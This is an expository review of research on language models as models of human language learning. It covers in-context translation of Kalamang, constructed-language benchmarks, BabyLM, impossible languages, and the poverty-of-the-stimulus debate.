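Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained small models to make better use of such materials. The models translated from other languages with dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages in the prompt, and training rewarded translations with higher chrF scores. Kalamang was not among the training languages. On the original Kalamang test sentences, with the same kinds of material in the prompt, the training raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights, for translation into Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6.

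Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations raised it only to 28.6, and fine-tuning made the model worse on four other unfamiliar languages. Using a dictionary and examples is therefore partly a skill that a model can gain or lose in training, separate from its knowledge of any one language.

Šnajdr and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement training and the test, leaving out one kind of material each time. The score for translation into Kalamang fell by only 1.5 points without grammar passages, compared with 7.3 without sentence pairs and 8.4 without dictionary entries. This agrees with Aycock and colleagues, but it isn't a strong test of whether grammatical explanations help. Each prompt contained only two grammar passages, which a program had chosen for their textual overlap, so many prompts may have lacked the rule the sentence required.

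There seems to be no published 2026 score for a leading model on the original test. Ravikumar and colleagues tested models on 500 other sentences, taken from the grammar book itself. With no materials in its prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 chrF++ translating into English, so it had apparently not memorized the book, which had been public since 2022. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 11.3 to 27.8 when its prompt included sections of the book, though any test sentences left in those sections would have inflated the result.

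The same method raised the score for Mandan, a Native American language with long, complex words, only from 10.5 to 11.2. Success with Kalamang therefore doesn't mean that a model can learn every language from its grammar.

### ConlangBench

Kalamang is useful because models' training data contains almost none of it. In contrast, the data often includes constructed languages, or conlangs, which people have invented. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, August 2026) tested 12 models on 21 conlangs. Thirteen were intended for international use, including Esperanto, Interlingua and Volapük. Five came from fiction or other artistic projects, including Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya. The other three, Láadan, Lojban and Toki Pona, were linguistic or philosophical experiments.

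A model can translate some constructed languages without having learned them, because their words resemble those of natural languages. In Interlingua, "All human beings are born free" begins *Tote le esseres human nasce libere*, which a reader of English and Italian can mostly guess. The Kotava version begins *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf*, which has no words that reader would recognize. Jeong and colleagues therefore compared 16 languages that borrowed their vocabulary from natural languages with five that invented it.

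They also scored the untranslated source sentence as a baseline, since English and Interlingua share many spellings. The table gives average chrF++ scores minus that baseline.

| Models | Vocabulary | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight models | Invented | −1.8 | 4.5 |
| Ten open-weight models | Borrowed | 5.9 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Invented | 15.6 | 31.1 |
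| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | Borrowed | 22.6 | 33.8 |

When translating from English into the invented vocabularies, the open-weight models did worse than if they had returned the English sentence unchanged. For "A woman is reading", only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct Klingon, *laDtaH be'*. The smallest OLMo model answered *nuqneH*, a well-known Klingon greeting.

These tests supplied no information about the languages, so the two strongest models must have learned Klingon in training. To estimate how much a model had already seen, Jeong and colleagues searched the public training text of OLMo 2 for eight-token runs from each conlang. Among languages with borrowed vocabulary, those that appeared more often in the text tended to have higher scores (correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 in the two directions). They found no such relationship among languages with invented vocabulary,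 but five languages are too few to rule one out.

Only one experiment tested learning from the prompt. For each word in a sentence from a constructed language, the researchers supplied the dictionary entry with the most similar spelling, then asked the model to translate the sentence into English. Qwen3.5-9B gained 9.8 points on invented vocabularies and 5.1 on borrowed ones, while OLMo-2-13B gained 8.2 and 6.2. Both models benefited more from the dictionary when they couldn't guess the words. But looking up words is only a small part of learning a language, and the prompts didn't explain any grammar.

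Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on sentence pairs. After about a million tokens, its score for translating English into Klingon rose from 7.9 to 56.5, and into Quenya from 8.6 to 68.3. The first 16,000 tokens of Klingon added only one point. But when Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a small translation model on a similar amount of Kalamang, it scored 34.2, about as well as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt. So fine-tuning does not always start slowly.

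### Following rules without example translations

These results do not settle whether a model can apply a grammatical rule it has only read. Researchers can test this by inventing a language and controlling which examples the model sees. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) did so by enciphering Latin and French, then varying whether the prompt included grammar explanations, example translations or both. Šnajdr and colleagues summarize the result as a measurable ability to learn from explanations, but a limited one for complex constructions. However, enciphered Latin still has Latin grammar, which the model already knew.

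Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, kept English words but changed the grammar. In a verb-first language, for example, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish". They tested models on 45 sentences in each of nine invented grammars and averaged the errors in word order and in grammatical markers, so a score of zero meant no errors.

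Gemini 2.5 Pro's error score fell from 54.2 with instructions alone to 14.7 after a review step with a summary of the grammar and four example sentences. GPT-5's fell from 45.9 to 34.8, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed, from 69.2 to 68.1. The review also gave the models a second chance to correct their work, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement.

The models made more errors with rare word orders, although moving an object to the front of a sentence is no harder in principle than moving a verb there. They may have relied partly on grammars from their training data.

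#### A tense-marking task

In September 2026, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues published *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, which reports results from tasks with no example answers. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. Zimmerman and colleagues argue against a strong version of the idea, which holds that a model's behaviour depends only on superficial regularities such as which words tend to occur together. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and a Qwen3 model with and without its step-by-step reasoning mode, running each task 50 times per model.

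One task requires translation between two invented systems that use the same three endings for different tenses:

| Tense | Ending in the first system | Ending in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| Past | *-qw* | *-jx* |
| Present | *-jx* | *-kz* |
| Future | *-kz* | *-qw* |

A model that copies *-qw* from the first system turns a past event into a future one. To keep the meaning, it has to replace *-qw* with *-jx*. The full task has about 15 such constraints, including changes to word order and vocabulary.

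All the models' answers were closer to the correct translation than random strings were, and Qwen3 with reasoning occasionally gave an exact match. A second translation task used numbers and punctuation, so that the answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median similarity was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for OLMo-2 and Llama 3.

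Another task tested whether models simply repeat unusual material from their prompts. Two prompts contained the same list of rare letter pairs, but one asked for an ordinary English story and the other for a story in a language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's stories, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs after the first prompt and 57% after the second, so having the list in the prompt was not enough to make the model use them often.

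#### What would count against the conclusion

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on the meaning of an instruction. This conclusion would have been weaker if the story prompts had produced similar numbers of rare pairs. In Llama 3, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Llama 3 was also the only model tested without instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and suitable responses. The ability to follow such rules may therefore depend on this further training, not just on learning to predict text.

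Random strings are too weak a baseline for the translation results, because an answer that copied words and endings from the prompt without converting them would also resemble the correct one. If such copying scored as well as the models, their similarity scores would not be evidence that they followed rules. Copying would not explain the exact matches, however.

A further test would replace "past", "present" and "future" with arbitrary labels. If models did equally well, they could be following a substitution table without using what they know about time. Even so, the results would rule out an explanation based only on common word sequences, which is enough for Zimmerman and colleagues to reject the strong claim. Zimmerman and colleagues use "meaning" broadly to refer to the content of an instruction, and do not claim that the models understand as people do or that the results demonstrate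 reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence that some models can apply unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence that they use the concepts behind them.

### What models, adults and infants have to work with

The models in these experiments start with most of what an infant has to discover. The table compares typical cases.

| | Model with the Kalamang materials | Adult in a language class | Linguist in the field | Infant |
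|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the language | Text | Speech and text | Speech | Speech |
| Word boundaries | Spaces show them | Spaces show them in writing | Linguist must find them | Infant must find them |
| Clues to meaning | English translations | Translations and situations | Speakers' translations and situations | Situations |
| Grammar | The book explains it | A teacher or book explains much of it | Linguist must work it out | Infant must work it out |
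| Earlier languages | Many | At least one | At least one, and training in linguistics | None |
| Corrections | None | Frequent | Speakers can reject a sentence | Few |

The translation of *sor* as "fish" links it to a word that appeared many times in the model's training data. An infant who hears *sor* while someone eats fish must work out whether it refers to the fish, the eating, the person or something else, and may still be learning what a fish is.

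The glosses also mark boundaries within words, which an infant would have to infer from speech. For example, the equals sign in *sor=at* separates the noun from the object marker. When Aycock and colleagues added glosses to the same sentence pairs, Gemini's score for translation into Kalamang rose from 26.6 to 33.7. Its score for translation into English did not improve, perhaps because a model doesn't need to produce the right Kalamang ending to understand a sentence.

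An adult language learner resembles the model more closely than an infant does, because the adult and the model can both use stated rules and translate into a language they know. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* accordingly takes the term "explicit learning" from research on second languages. But adults in a class also practise speaking, receive corrections and have to remember the language the next day, whereas the model can consult its prompt throughout the test. Visser's grammar was also written to describe the language for linguists rather than to teach it to learners.

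Like the model, a field linguist already knows about grammar, but the linguist starts with much less help. The linguist asks speakers questions, divides their speech into words and tests possible rules on new sentences. The model receives the grammar and dictionary that this work produces. The closest human parallel is therefore a linguist who translates using someone else's grammar and dictionary, as the human in the Kalamang test did.

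Even that linguist may use the materials differently than a model does. Aycock and colleagues cite evidence that people learn problem-solving tasks more efficiently from worked examples with explanations than by discovering the method themselves, but their models gained most from translations without explanations. They draw this contrast tentatively, and the people studied were not learning Kalamang. A direct comparison would give some linguists only the translated examples and others only the explanations, then test them on the same sentences as the models.

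Removing the English from the prompt would not make the model much more like an infant, because it would still have learned English and many other languages in training. A closer comparison has to start with a network that knows no language.

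## Training a model from scratch on a designed or child-sized language

A network that starts from random weights has had no exposure to language, so the experimenter controls everything it learns from. Some researchers limit the training text to about as many words as a child hears, then test how much grammar the network has learned. Others alter or invent the language itself to find out which patterns a network learns easily and which it learns first.

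### The BabyLM challenge

Language models usually train on trillions of words. By about the age of five, children have heard something like 50 million words and process sentences much as adults do. In the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers try to build the best model they can from a comparable amount of text. Its two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. The organizers hope to make training cheaper and to learn how children acquire grammar.

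In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) review the best entries from the first three competitions, alongside related studies, and question how closely the training resembles a child's experience. The competitions limit the size of the training text, but the first two allowed any number of passes through it, and later ones have allowed ten. A model in the larger track can therefore process a billion words, while a child hears each utterance once. The organizers argued that people also remember what they have heard and can go on learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is a substantial assumption about memory that the organizers did not justify.

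The text also differs from what a child hears. In the corpus for the second competition, 58% of the words came from transcribed speech (counting film subtitles), and only half of that was child-directed. Entrants can also supply their own text. The 2024 winner added educational web pages and computer-generated text, which cut the share of child-directed speech to about 10%. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no child-directed speech. Researchers have not agreed on what mixture would be realistic.

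#### Scores below the human level

The main test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 minimal pairs of English sentences. Guessing would score 0.50, and individual people score about 0.9.

The best small model, GPT-BERT, scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. It learned partly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, which a listener can't do. GPT-2, which only predicts the next word, scored 0.75 after training on 100 million words. GPT-BERT's small gain from ten times as much text matches what Bazin and colleagues found across studies. Much of the learning happens within the first 10 million words, and more text helps little with the constructions that are hard for models.

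Linguists cite some of those constructions because children seem to master them with little evidence. On PoSH-Bench, a test of such cases, GPT-2 scored 0.65 after training on 10 million words. On the part about how English forms questions, it scored barely above chance, whatever text it was trained on.

#### Mixed effects of child-directed speech

If child-directed speech is well suited to teaching a language, a model might learn more from it than from an encyclopedia. In one of the reviewed studies, GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score after training on 4.3 million words of conversations with children as it did after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another, GPT-2 did better after training on a mixture that was mostly transcribed speech than after training on Wikipedia. Training on simple sentences before complicated ones, roughly the order in which children encounter them, has not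 helped consistently.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that models and children learn in computationally different ways, because the kind of input should affect a good model of a child. The lack of such an effect is weaker evidence for their conclusion than the low scores are. Researchers disagree about how much child-directed speech matters even to children, and the Tsimane children of Bolivia hear very little of it. Transcripts also leave out much of what might make such speech useful, including who is talking and what they are pointing at, and this may be why a model gains nothing from them.

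### Noun phrases with only one modifier

An experimenter can also remove one construction from the training text and see whether the model still learns it. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld did this in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, borrowing the design from experiments with people.

English speakers say *these two fluffy dogs*, not *fluffy two these dogs*. The order follows the meaning, since *fluffy* describes the dogs, *two* counts the fluffy dogs, and *these* picks out which two. Languages that put these words after the noun often have the mirror image, with the adjective still closest to the noun. In a sample of 576 languages, 472 used orders that fit the meaning in this way. In 2014 Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught people an artificial language in which every noun had at most one modifier, then asked for phrases with two. People tended to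 produce the orders that fit the meaning, although they had seen no phrases with two modifiers in the language. Later experiments found the same preference in people whose native language goes against it.

Those participants had all grown up with a language in which nouns can have several modifiers. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld could remove such phrases from their models' training data. They took about 100 million tokens of English Wikipedia and found every noun phrase that contained more than one of three modifiers: a demonstrative (such as *these*), a numeral and an adjective. They replaced each of these phrases with versions that had one modifier, so *these two dogs* became *these dogs* in one sentence and *two dogs* in another. The change affected 148,367 of about six million sentences. They then trained transformers of three sizes, five of each, and compared the probabilities the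 models assigned to the usual and the swapped order in 150 phrases.

| Model size (weights) | Preferred the usual order | Demonstrative and numeral only |
|---|---|---|
| 52 million | 76.0% | 94% |
| 110 million | 73.3% | 94% |
| 350 million | 70.0% | 80% |

All three results were reliably above the 50% expected from guessing, and the differences between sizes were not significant. But the models' preferences were weakest for phrases with a demonstrative and an adjective, where people's are usually strongest.

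#### Word association as an explanation

Culbertson and others have suggested that people may get their preference from how strongly words go together. *Fluffy* occurs with a small range of nouns, whereas *these* can occur with almost any plural noun, so a learner that keeps closely associated words together would put *fluffy* next to *dogs*. The usual measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

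PMI(modifier, noun) = log [ P(modifier and noun together) / (P(modifier) × P(noun)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and higher when they occur together more often. In the training text, the average PMI with the noun was 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives, which is the right ranking to produce the usual order.

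The explanation failed when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld applied it to individual phrases. For each phrase, they predicted that the modifier with the higher PMI would go next to the noun. These predictions matched the models' preferences only 52% to 54% of the time, and the preferences were no stronger when the difference in PMI was larger. This is evidence against an explanation based on particular pairs of words, but the models may still have learned something about adjectives as a group, such as that they stay close to nouns.

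Phrases such as *the two dogs* are another possible source, since the filter did not count *the* as a modifier and so could have left them in the text. A model that had learned that *these* occurs in much the same places as *the* could have inferred *these two dogs* from them. This would explain the strong preference with numerals, but the models should then have had an equally strong preference for *these fluffy dogs*, and they did not.

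Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld conclude that a learner doesn't need strong innate constraints to develop this preference. Their results support this conclusion for English, where the rest of the language may contain indirect clues. They have not tested their models on a language with a different order.

### Impossible languages

Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models would learn an impossible language, one no human could acquire, just as easily as a real one, and that the models' success with English therefore reveals nothing about people. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models on English text altered in ways no known language resembles. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others reversed all or part of it. In others, the ending that marks a verb as singular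 or plural came four words after the verb, as in *She feed the old grey cat -s*.

They compared the languages by perplexity, which converts a model's average prediction error into a number of choices:

perplexity = 2^(average error in bits per token)

Models trained on languages that humans could learn reached lower perplexities in fewer training steps than models trained on impossible languages. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Kallini and colleagues took the difference as evidence against Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well.

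#### Harder to learn or harder to predict

Randomly shuffling the words in sentences makes any language less predictable. Five different words can come in 120 orders, so shuffling a five-word sentence adds at most log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, of uncertainty (about 1.4 bits per word), which no learner could remove. Reversing sentences adds no uncertainty because each reversed sentence corresponds to exactly one original, so if a model does worse on reversed English, the reason must lie in the model.

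*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* similarly objects that the languages on which models did badly were merely random or more complex, and that models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English. In 2020 Mitchell and Bowers had already found that recurrent networks could learn to match verbs with singular and plural nouns in partly reversed sentences.

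*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2026) repeated the comparison with more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases, GPT-2 learned a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. In a weaker test, the learning curves also did not systematically separate natural languages as a group from impossible ones.

In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) altered English and Japanese just enough to break tendencies that most languages follow. Models learned the altered versions more slowly than the originals but eventually did about as well on some measures.

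When an alteration does make a language harder for models to learn, the main reason seems to be information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. *Language Re-generation* (2026) credits a 2025 study with establishing this. A shuffle can put an adjective far from its noun, and a model that relies on nearby words will do worse. People also find it easier to process related words that are close together, so people and models may share this bias without sharing anything specific to grammar.

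The bias may also weaken as models grow. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models can learn impossible languages as long as the alteration preserves the meaning, and that they are less sensitive to changes in structure. If so, some of what Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 reflects the limits of a small network.

#### Understanding and producing an impossible language

A difference in perplexity doesn't explain why a language doesn't exist, since speakers could tolerate one that took a little longer to learn. Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026), in *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, therefore trained GPT-2-style models on altered versions of English and used two kinds of test to look for particular abilities that might break down.

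The models' scores on BLiMP's minimal pairs fell only gradually as the alterations disturbed information locality more. But when the models had to generate sentences, those trained on impossible languages produced far fewer good ones once the sentences got longer. Janarthan and colleagues suggest that such languages may not exist because speakers could not produce them well enough to pass them on.

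This fits how children learn a language from what other people manage to say. But the experiment measured the output of single models. A direct test would train a second model on the first one's sentences, a third on the second's, and so on, to see whether an impossible language survives or drifts toward a possible one.

### Whether broad patterns come first

Gerken's infants seemed to choose between a broad pattern and a narrow one after hearing a few strings. Theories of child language differ on which kind children learn first over a longer period. In one, children first learn how particular words work, such as how a sentence with *kick* shows who kicked whom, and only later notice that many verbs work alike. In another, they start with general patterns and learn the restrictions afterwards. Researchers can look directly for the order in which a network learns broad and narrow patterns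 by testing copies saved during training.

#### A language with three levels of rule

Elizabeth Wonnacott, who had taught children the language with two particles, took up the question in Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*. Every string in their invented language has an M-word, an N-word, a P-word and a Q-word, in that order, with 40 words of each type. A filler word at the beginning or end keeps the network from relying on position. Each P-word also restricts which Q-words can follow, so a network can know the language more or less precisely:

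| What the network has learned | Q-words it considers possible | Training step by which one network had learned it |
|---|---|---|
| A Q-word follows a P-word | 40 | 24,000 |
| Each half of the P-words goes with half of the Q-words | 20 | 69,000 |
| Each quarter of the P-words goes with a quarter of the Q-words | 10 | 134,000 |

Wang and colleagues trained 100 small transformers, which on average learned the rules in the same order, from broad to narrow. Changing the order of the word types made no difference.

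Partway through training, one network overgeneralized, much like a child who says *feets*. After 15,000 steps, its 40 most probable words after a certain P-word were exactly the 40 Q-words, but the ten correct ones were mixed in with 30 that had never followed that P-word in training. No N-word or P-word had followed it either, yet the network ranked all of those lower, so its mistakes stayed within the right category.

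The networks may learn in this order without any special preference for abstraction. Knowing that a Q-word comes next cuts the possibilities from all 170 words in the language to 40, which reduces prediction error by log₂(170/40), or 2.1 bits. Each of the narrower rules then halves the possibilities, which reduces the error by one more bit. Every string is also evidence for the broad rule, while only a quarter of the strings are relevant to any one of the narrowest rules. Training that reduces error as fast as possible should therefore learn the broad rule first. The networks were also tiny, with only four numbers to represent each word, which limits how much detail they can encode.

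#### Verbs in GPT-2

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for the same order in a model of real English. They used saved copies of GPT-2 small from throughout its training on web text, far more than a child hears. One comparison was between 35 verbs such as *give* and *sell*, where the phrase after *to* is usually a recipient, and 36 verbs such as *go* and *walk*, where it is usually a place. At each stage, they collected the model's predictions for the word after *to the* and measured how different they were for each pair of verbs:

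difference between *P* and *Q* = H((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½[H(*P*) + H(*Q*)]

*P* and *Q* are the predictions for the two verbs, and H is entropy. The result is zero if the predictions are identical.

The two classes of verb became distinguishable about 50 training steps before verbs in the same class began to differ from one another. For two other classes, both changes happened together. Individual verbs never separated first. Jian and Manning built a simple learner that counted which words occurred with each verb, and in that learner individual verbs separated before the classes did. They concluded that GPT-2 has a bias toward abstraction.

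#### The same order without abstraction

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a learner with no abstractions at all can produce this order. Their simulated learner keeps separate records for every verb and never compares them. It estimates the probability of a word after a verb as

(times the word has followed the verb + *k*) / (observations of the verb + *k* × vocabulary size)

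The larger *k* is, the more slowly the learner's predictions change with evidence. Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words, each starting with a probability of 0.1%, and one word has followed a verb in two of ten observations. The learner now gives that word a probability of 18% if *k* is 0.001, but only 0.3% if *k* is 1.

| *k* | Classes separated first | Individual verbs separated first |
|---|---|---|
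| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

(In the remaining runs, the two happened together or one never happened.)

The reason is how Jian and Manning defined the two events. Classes count as separate when verbs differ more from the other class than from their own, however small the differences are, but individual verbs count as separate only when their average difference exceeds a fixed threshold. A cautious learner's estimates move slowly from their starting point, so they can meet the first definition long before the second. Houghton and Kapatsinski claim only that this test can't detect abstractions in GPT-2, not that GPT-2 lacks them. They also doubt that a network's knowledge of classes can be separated from its knowledge of individual verbs, since part of learning how *give* behaves is learning what it shares with *sell*.

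Their objection is weaker against Wang and colleagues' result. A learner that kept a separate record for each P-word would spread its leftover probability evenly over every word it had not seen in that position, so it would not rank the 30 wrong Q-words above the N-words. The transformers did rank them higher, so they must have pooled what they learned from different P-words, which is at least a first step toward forming a category.

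### Giving a network a bias before it learns

All the networks so far in this section began with random weights and needed a great many examples. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a network starting weights that would let it learn a new language from a few strings.

The bias comes from a Bayesian model by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. Its hypotheses are languages defined by combining a few basic operations, such as "one or more copies of" and "either this or that". For example, an A, then one or more Cs, then either F or B gives *ACF*, *ACB*, *ACCF* and so on. Before any data, the model assigns higher probability to languages with shorter definitions. It can learn many patterns from ten or fewer strings, but it is far too slow to learn English from millions of words.

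To transfer this preference to a recurrent network, McCoy and Griffiths repeated the following procedure 25,000 times:

1. Draw a language at random from the Bayesian model, so that simple languages come up most often.
2. Generate two sets of strings from it, one for training and one for testing.
3. Copy the network and train the copy on the first set.
4. Measure the copy's errors on the second set.
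5. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.

Training improves the original network's weights as a starting point, so that a copy can learn any of many different languages in a few steps. The original network never has to learn any one language itself.

They then tested the network on 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used. It learned from about as few examples as the Bayesian model did, while an identical network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. The Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days per language, and the network took at most five minutes.

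#### How well the bias holds up

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network received a Bayesian prior. A prior influences learning throughout, whereas starting weights only determine where learning begins. McCoy and Griffiths had trained each copy of the network for 6 to 15 passes through its strings. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the copies got better on the training strings and worse on new ones. A Bayesian learner would normally resist such overfitting.

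They also object to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most common strings of each language. One of the languages consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs (*AB*, *AABB*, *AAABBB*). To get every string right, a learner has to count. Well and colleagues checked whether the network expected the string to end at the right point, for up to 1,000 As:

| Training strings | Most As in training | Score on the 25 most common strings | Most As with the right ending |
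|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1.00 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1.00 | 45 |

The network went well beyond its training strings. A perfect score after 1,000 strings required some generalization, because at least nine of the 25 common strings were longer than any in training. But the network had not learned to count, and training it on 100 times as many strings barely helped. Yang and Piantadosi's model found the exact rule, so it would be right for any number.

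Strings with more than 38 As occur about once in five million in this language, so the failure hardly affects how well the network predicts ordinary strings. It does weaken the claim that the network learns the same rule as the Bayesian model, but the right starting weights still let a network learn from a tenth as many examples. Finding those weights took 25,000 practice languages, and the network does well only if someone stops its training in time.

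#### From invented languages to English

McCoy and Griffiths also trained the network on 8.6 million words that parents had said to children, which would fit within BabyLM's smaller limit. In their 2023 preprint, its perplexity was 19.67, compared with 19.75 for the same network with random starting weights. The difference is reliable but tiny. Starting weights should matter more when there is less text to learn from, and with a small network and one thirty-second of the text, perplexity was 51.2, compared with 57.4 for random starting weights.

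The bias had its clearest effect where English resembles the invented languages. One of the basic operations repeats a unit any number of times, and English does something similar in *the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen*. The network with the prepared weights was usually better than the ordinary network at telling good sentences from bad ones when they contained several repetitions. On one set of minimal pairs, sentences with repetitions accounted for almost all of its advantage. Without them, it scored 0.733 and the ordinary network scored 0.732.

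McCoy and Griffiths propose the procedure as a way to compare theories of what children bring to language. Researchers could build each theory's proposed bias into a network, train all the networks on what children hear, and see which one learns most like a child. McCoy and Griffiths do not suggest that children get their biases by practising on thousands of languages.

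## What a model's result can show about children

Researchers use models to argue for four kinds of conclusion about children: that learning a certain pattern requires no built-in grammar, that infants learn it the way a model does, that infants have something innate that a model lacks, and that a model's mechanism is worth looking for in infants. Each conclusion needs different premises, but all four depend on which part of a model's history researchers match to which part of a child's.

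### What stands for the infant's session

If a prompt stands for the infant's two minutes of listening, pretraining has to stand for everything that came before, including evolution and months of hearing speech. The analogy merges what the infant inherited with what it learned, so it can't help settle a dispute about innateness. If a model continues *wo fe* with *wo*, a nativist can compare pretraining to evolution, and an opponent can compare it to experience. McCoy and Griffiths separated the two by taking their network's starting weights from invented languages and its experience from parents' speech.

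A short training run that starts from random weights has no counterpart to human evolution or to an infant's earlier listening. If the run starts from a pretrained model, the pretraining stands in for both without separating them.

Behaviour gives some guidance on which kind of learning a session involves. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, compare in-context learning to working memory, and learning in the weights to the slower brain changes behind long-term memory. They start from the finding that when a simple rule separates two categories, people learn better if the examples are grouped by category (an effect size of 0.47). When no simple rule does, people learn better if the examples are mixed (0.33).

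Russin and colleagues gave networks a version of this task with 64 items, each with two features, comparable to the length and slope of a line. The category depended on a single feature in one condition and on a combination of the two in the other. Networks that learned only by changing their weights did better with mixed examples in both conditions, while a network that could also learn in context showed the same pattern as people.

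Their explanation is that errors drive changes to the weights. When the network finds the rule in context, it makes few errors, so its weights hardly change. When it can't find a rule, it makes more errors and learns more slowly, by changing its weights. The same account fits a trade-off in people, who later remember less of what they learned quickly in working memory.

To get this match, Russin and colleagues first had to train the network on many tasks that all had simple rules and grouped examples, so that its in-context learning would benefit from grouping. The result shows that one network can combine both kinds of learning, but it doesn't explain why people benefit from grouping. Large language models without this preparation also did better with grouped examples on a related task, so the effect can arise from more ordinary training.

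An infant's session could involve both kinds of learning too. Gomez and Gerken's one-year-olds still showed a preference after a five-minute break, so they had probably stored something from the strings and were not just holding the last few in mind.

#### People and models on the same sentences

In their 2025 conference paper *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland compared people with models that learned in each of the two ways. They taught 72 American adults an invented ranking of five famous people by their skill at chess. Each training sentence compared two neighbours in the ranking, always in the same order, and participants learned whether it was true or false. In the test, participants who had learned that Lincoln was better than Einstein might have to judge whether Einstein was worse than Lincoln. They also had to compare people further apart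 in the ranking.

The analysis included the 54 participants who learned the training sentences well enough. They answered 90% of the test questions correctly when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, and 86% when it put Presley higher. Three open models, fine-tuned until they got every training sentence right, scored 79% and 73%. The models did no better than guessing on the reversed sentences. They did better when the training sentences were in their prompts, but still not as well as people.

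Thirty-seven participants reported having the whole ranking in mind during the test, and they made very few errors. The models did not construct a ranking on their own, but did about as well as these participants when the researchers put one in the prompt.

Newer models have since replaced all three, and the participants were literate adults who received feedback, so neither the models nor the adults closely resemble infants. But Han and McClelland give a reason to be cautious about using fine-tuning to stand in for an infant's session. A model can store every training sentence and still fail to use the information in a slightly different form. Its failure on new strings may therefore be better evidence about fine-tuning than about what can be learned from the training strings.

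The best way to compare a model with an infant depends on the question. A network that starts from random weights is better for studying what a learner must already have, because researchers know its starting point. Prompting a trained model is closer to the infant's experimental session, but the model's success doesn't show where its ability to use the prompt came from.

### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

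If even one network without built-in grammar learns a pattern, then learning that pattern doesn't require built-in grammar. This holds only if the network learned the pattern itself and not a shortcut that passes the same test. To conclude that children could learn the pattern without built-in grammar, one also has to assume that the network had no more to learn from than a child does.

This reasoning challenges the best-known case for innate grammar, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. In outline, it goes:

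1. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many different grammars.
2. Children nevertheless arrive at grammars with the same complex rules.
3. Something besides the sentences must therefore guide them.
4. That something is a set of innate constraints specific to language, which Noam Chomsky called Universal Grammar.

English questions are a standard example. A child who hears *The dog is hungry* and *Is the dog hungry?* could conclude that speakers move either the first *is* or the main clause's *is* to the front. The two rules give different results for *The dog that is barking is hungry*. Moving the first *is* gives *Is the dog that barking is hungry?*, which no English speaker accepts. Supporters of the argument say that children seldom hear the sentences that would reveal the right rule, yet they learn it.

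In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) accept that examples alone never determine how to generalize from them, so every learner needs some inductive bias. They dispute that this bias has to be a set of strict limits on which grammars a child can consider.

Older theories of machine learning seemed to require strict limits on the hypotheses a learner can consider, because a learner with too many might memorize its examples. Modern networks are large enough to do that, yet they generalize well. As researchers enlarge a network, its errors on new examples typically fall, then rise as it starts to memorize, then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The likely reason is that large networks are strongly biased toward simple solutions, although they can represent complicated ones. Universal Grammar could still exist, but its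 supporters can no longer argue that learning would be impossible without strict limits.

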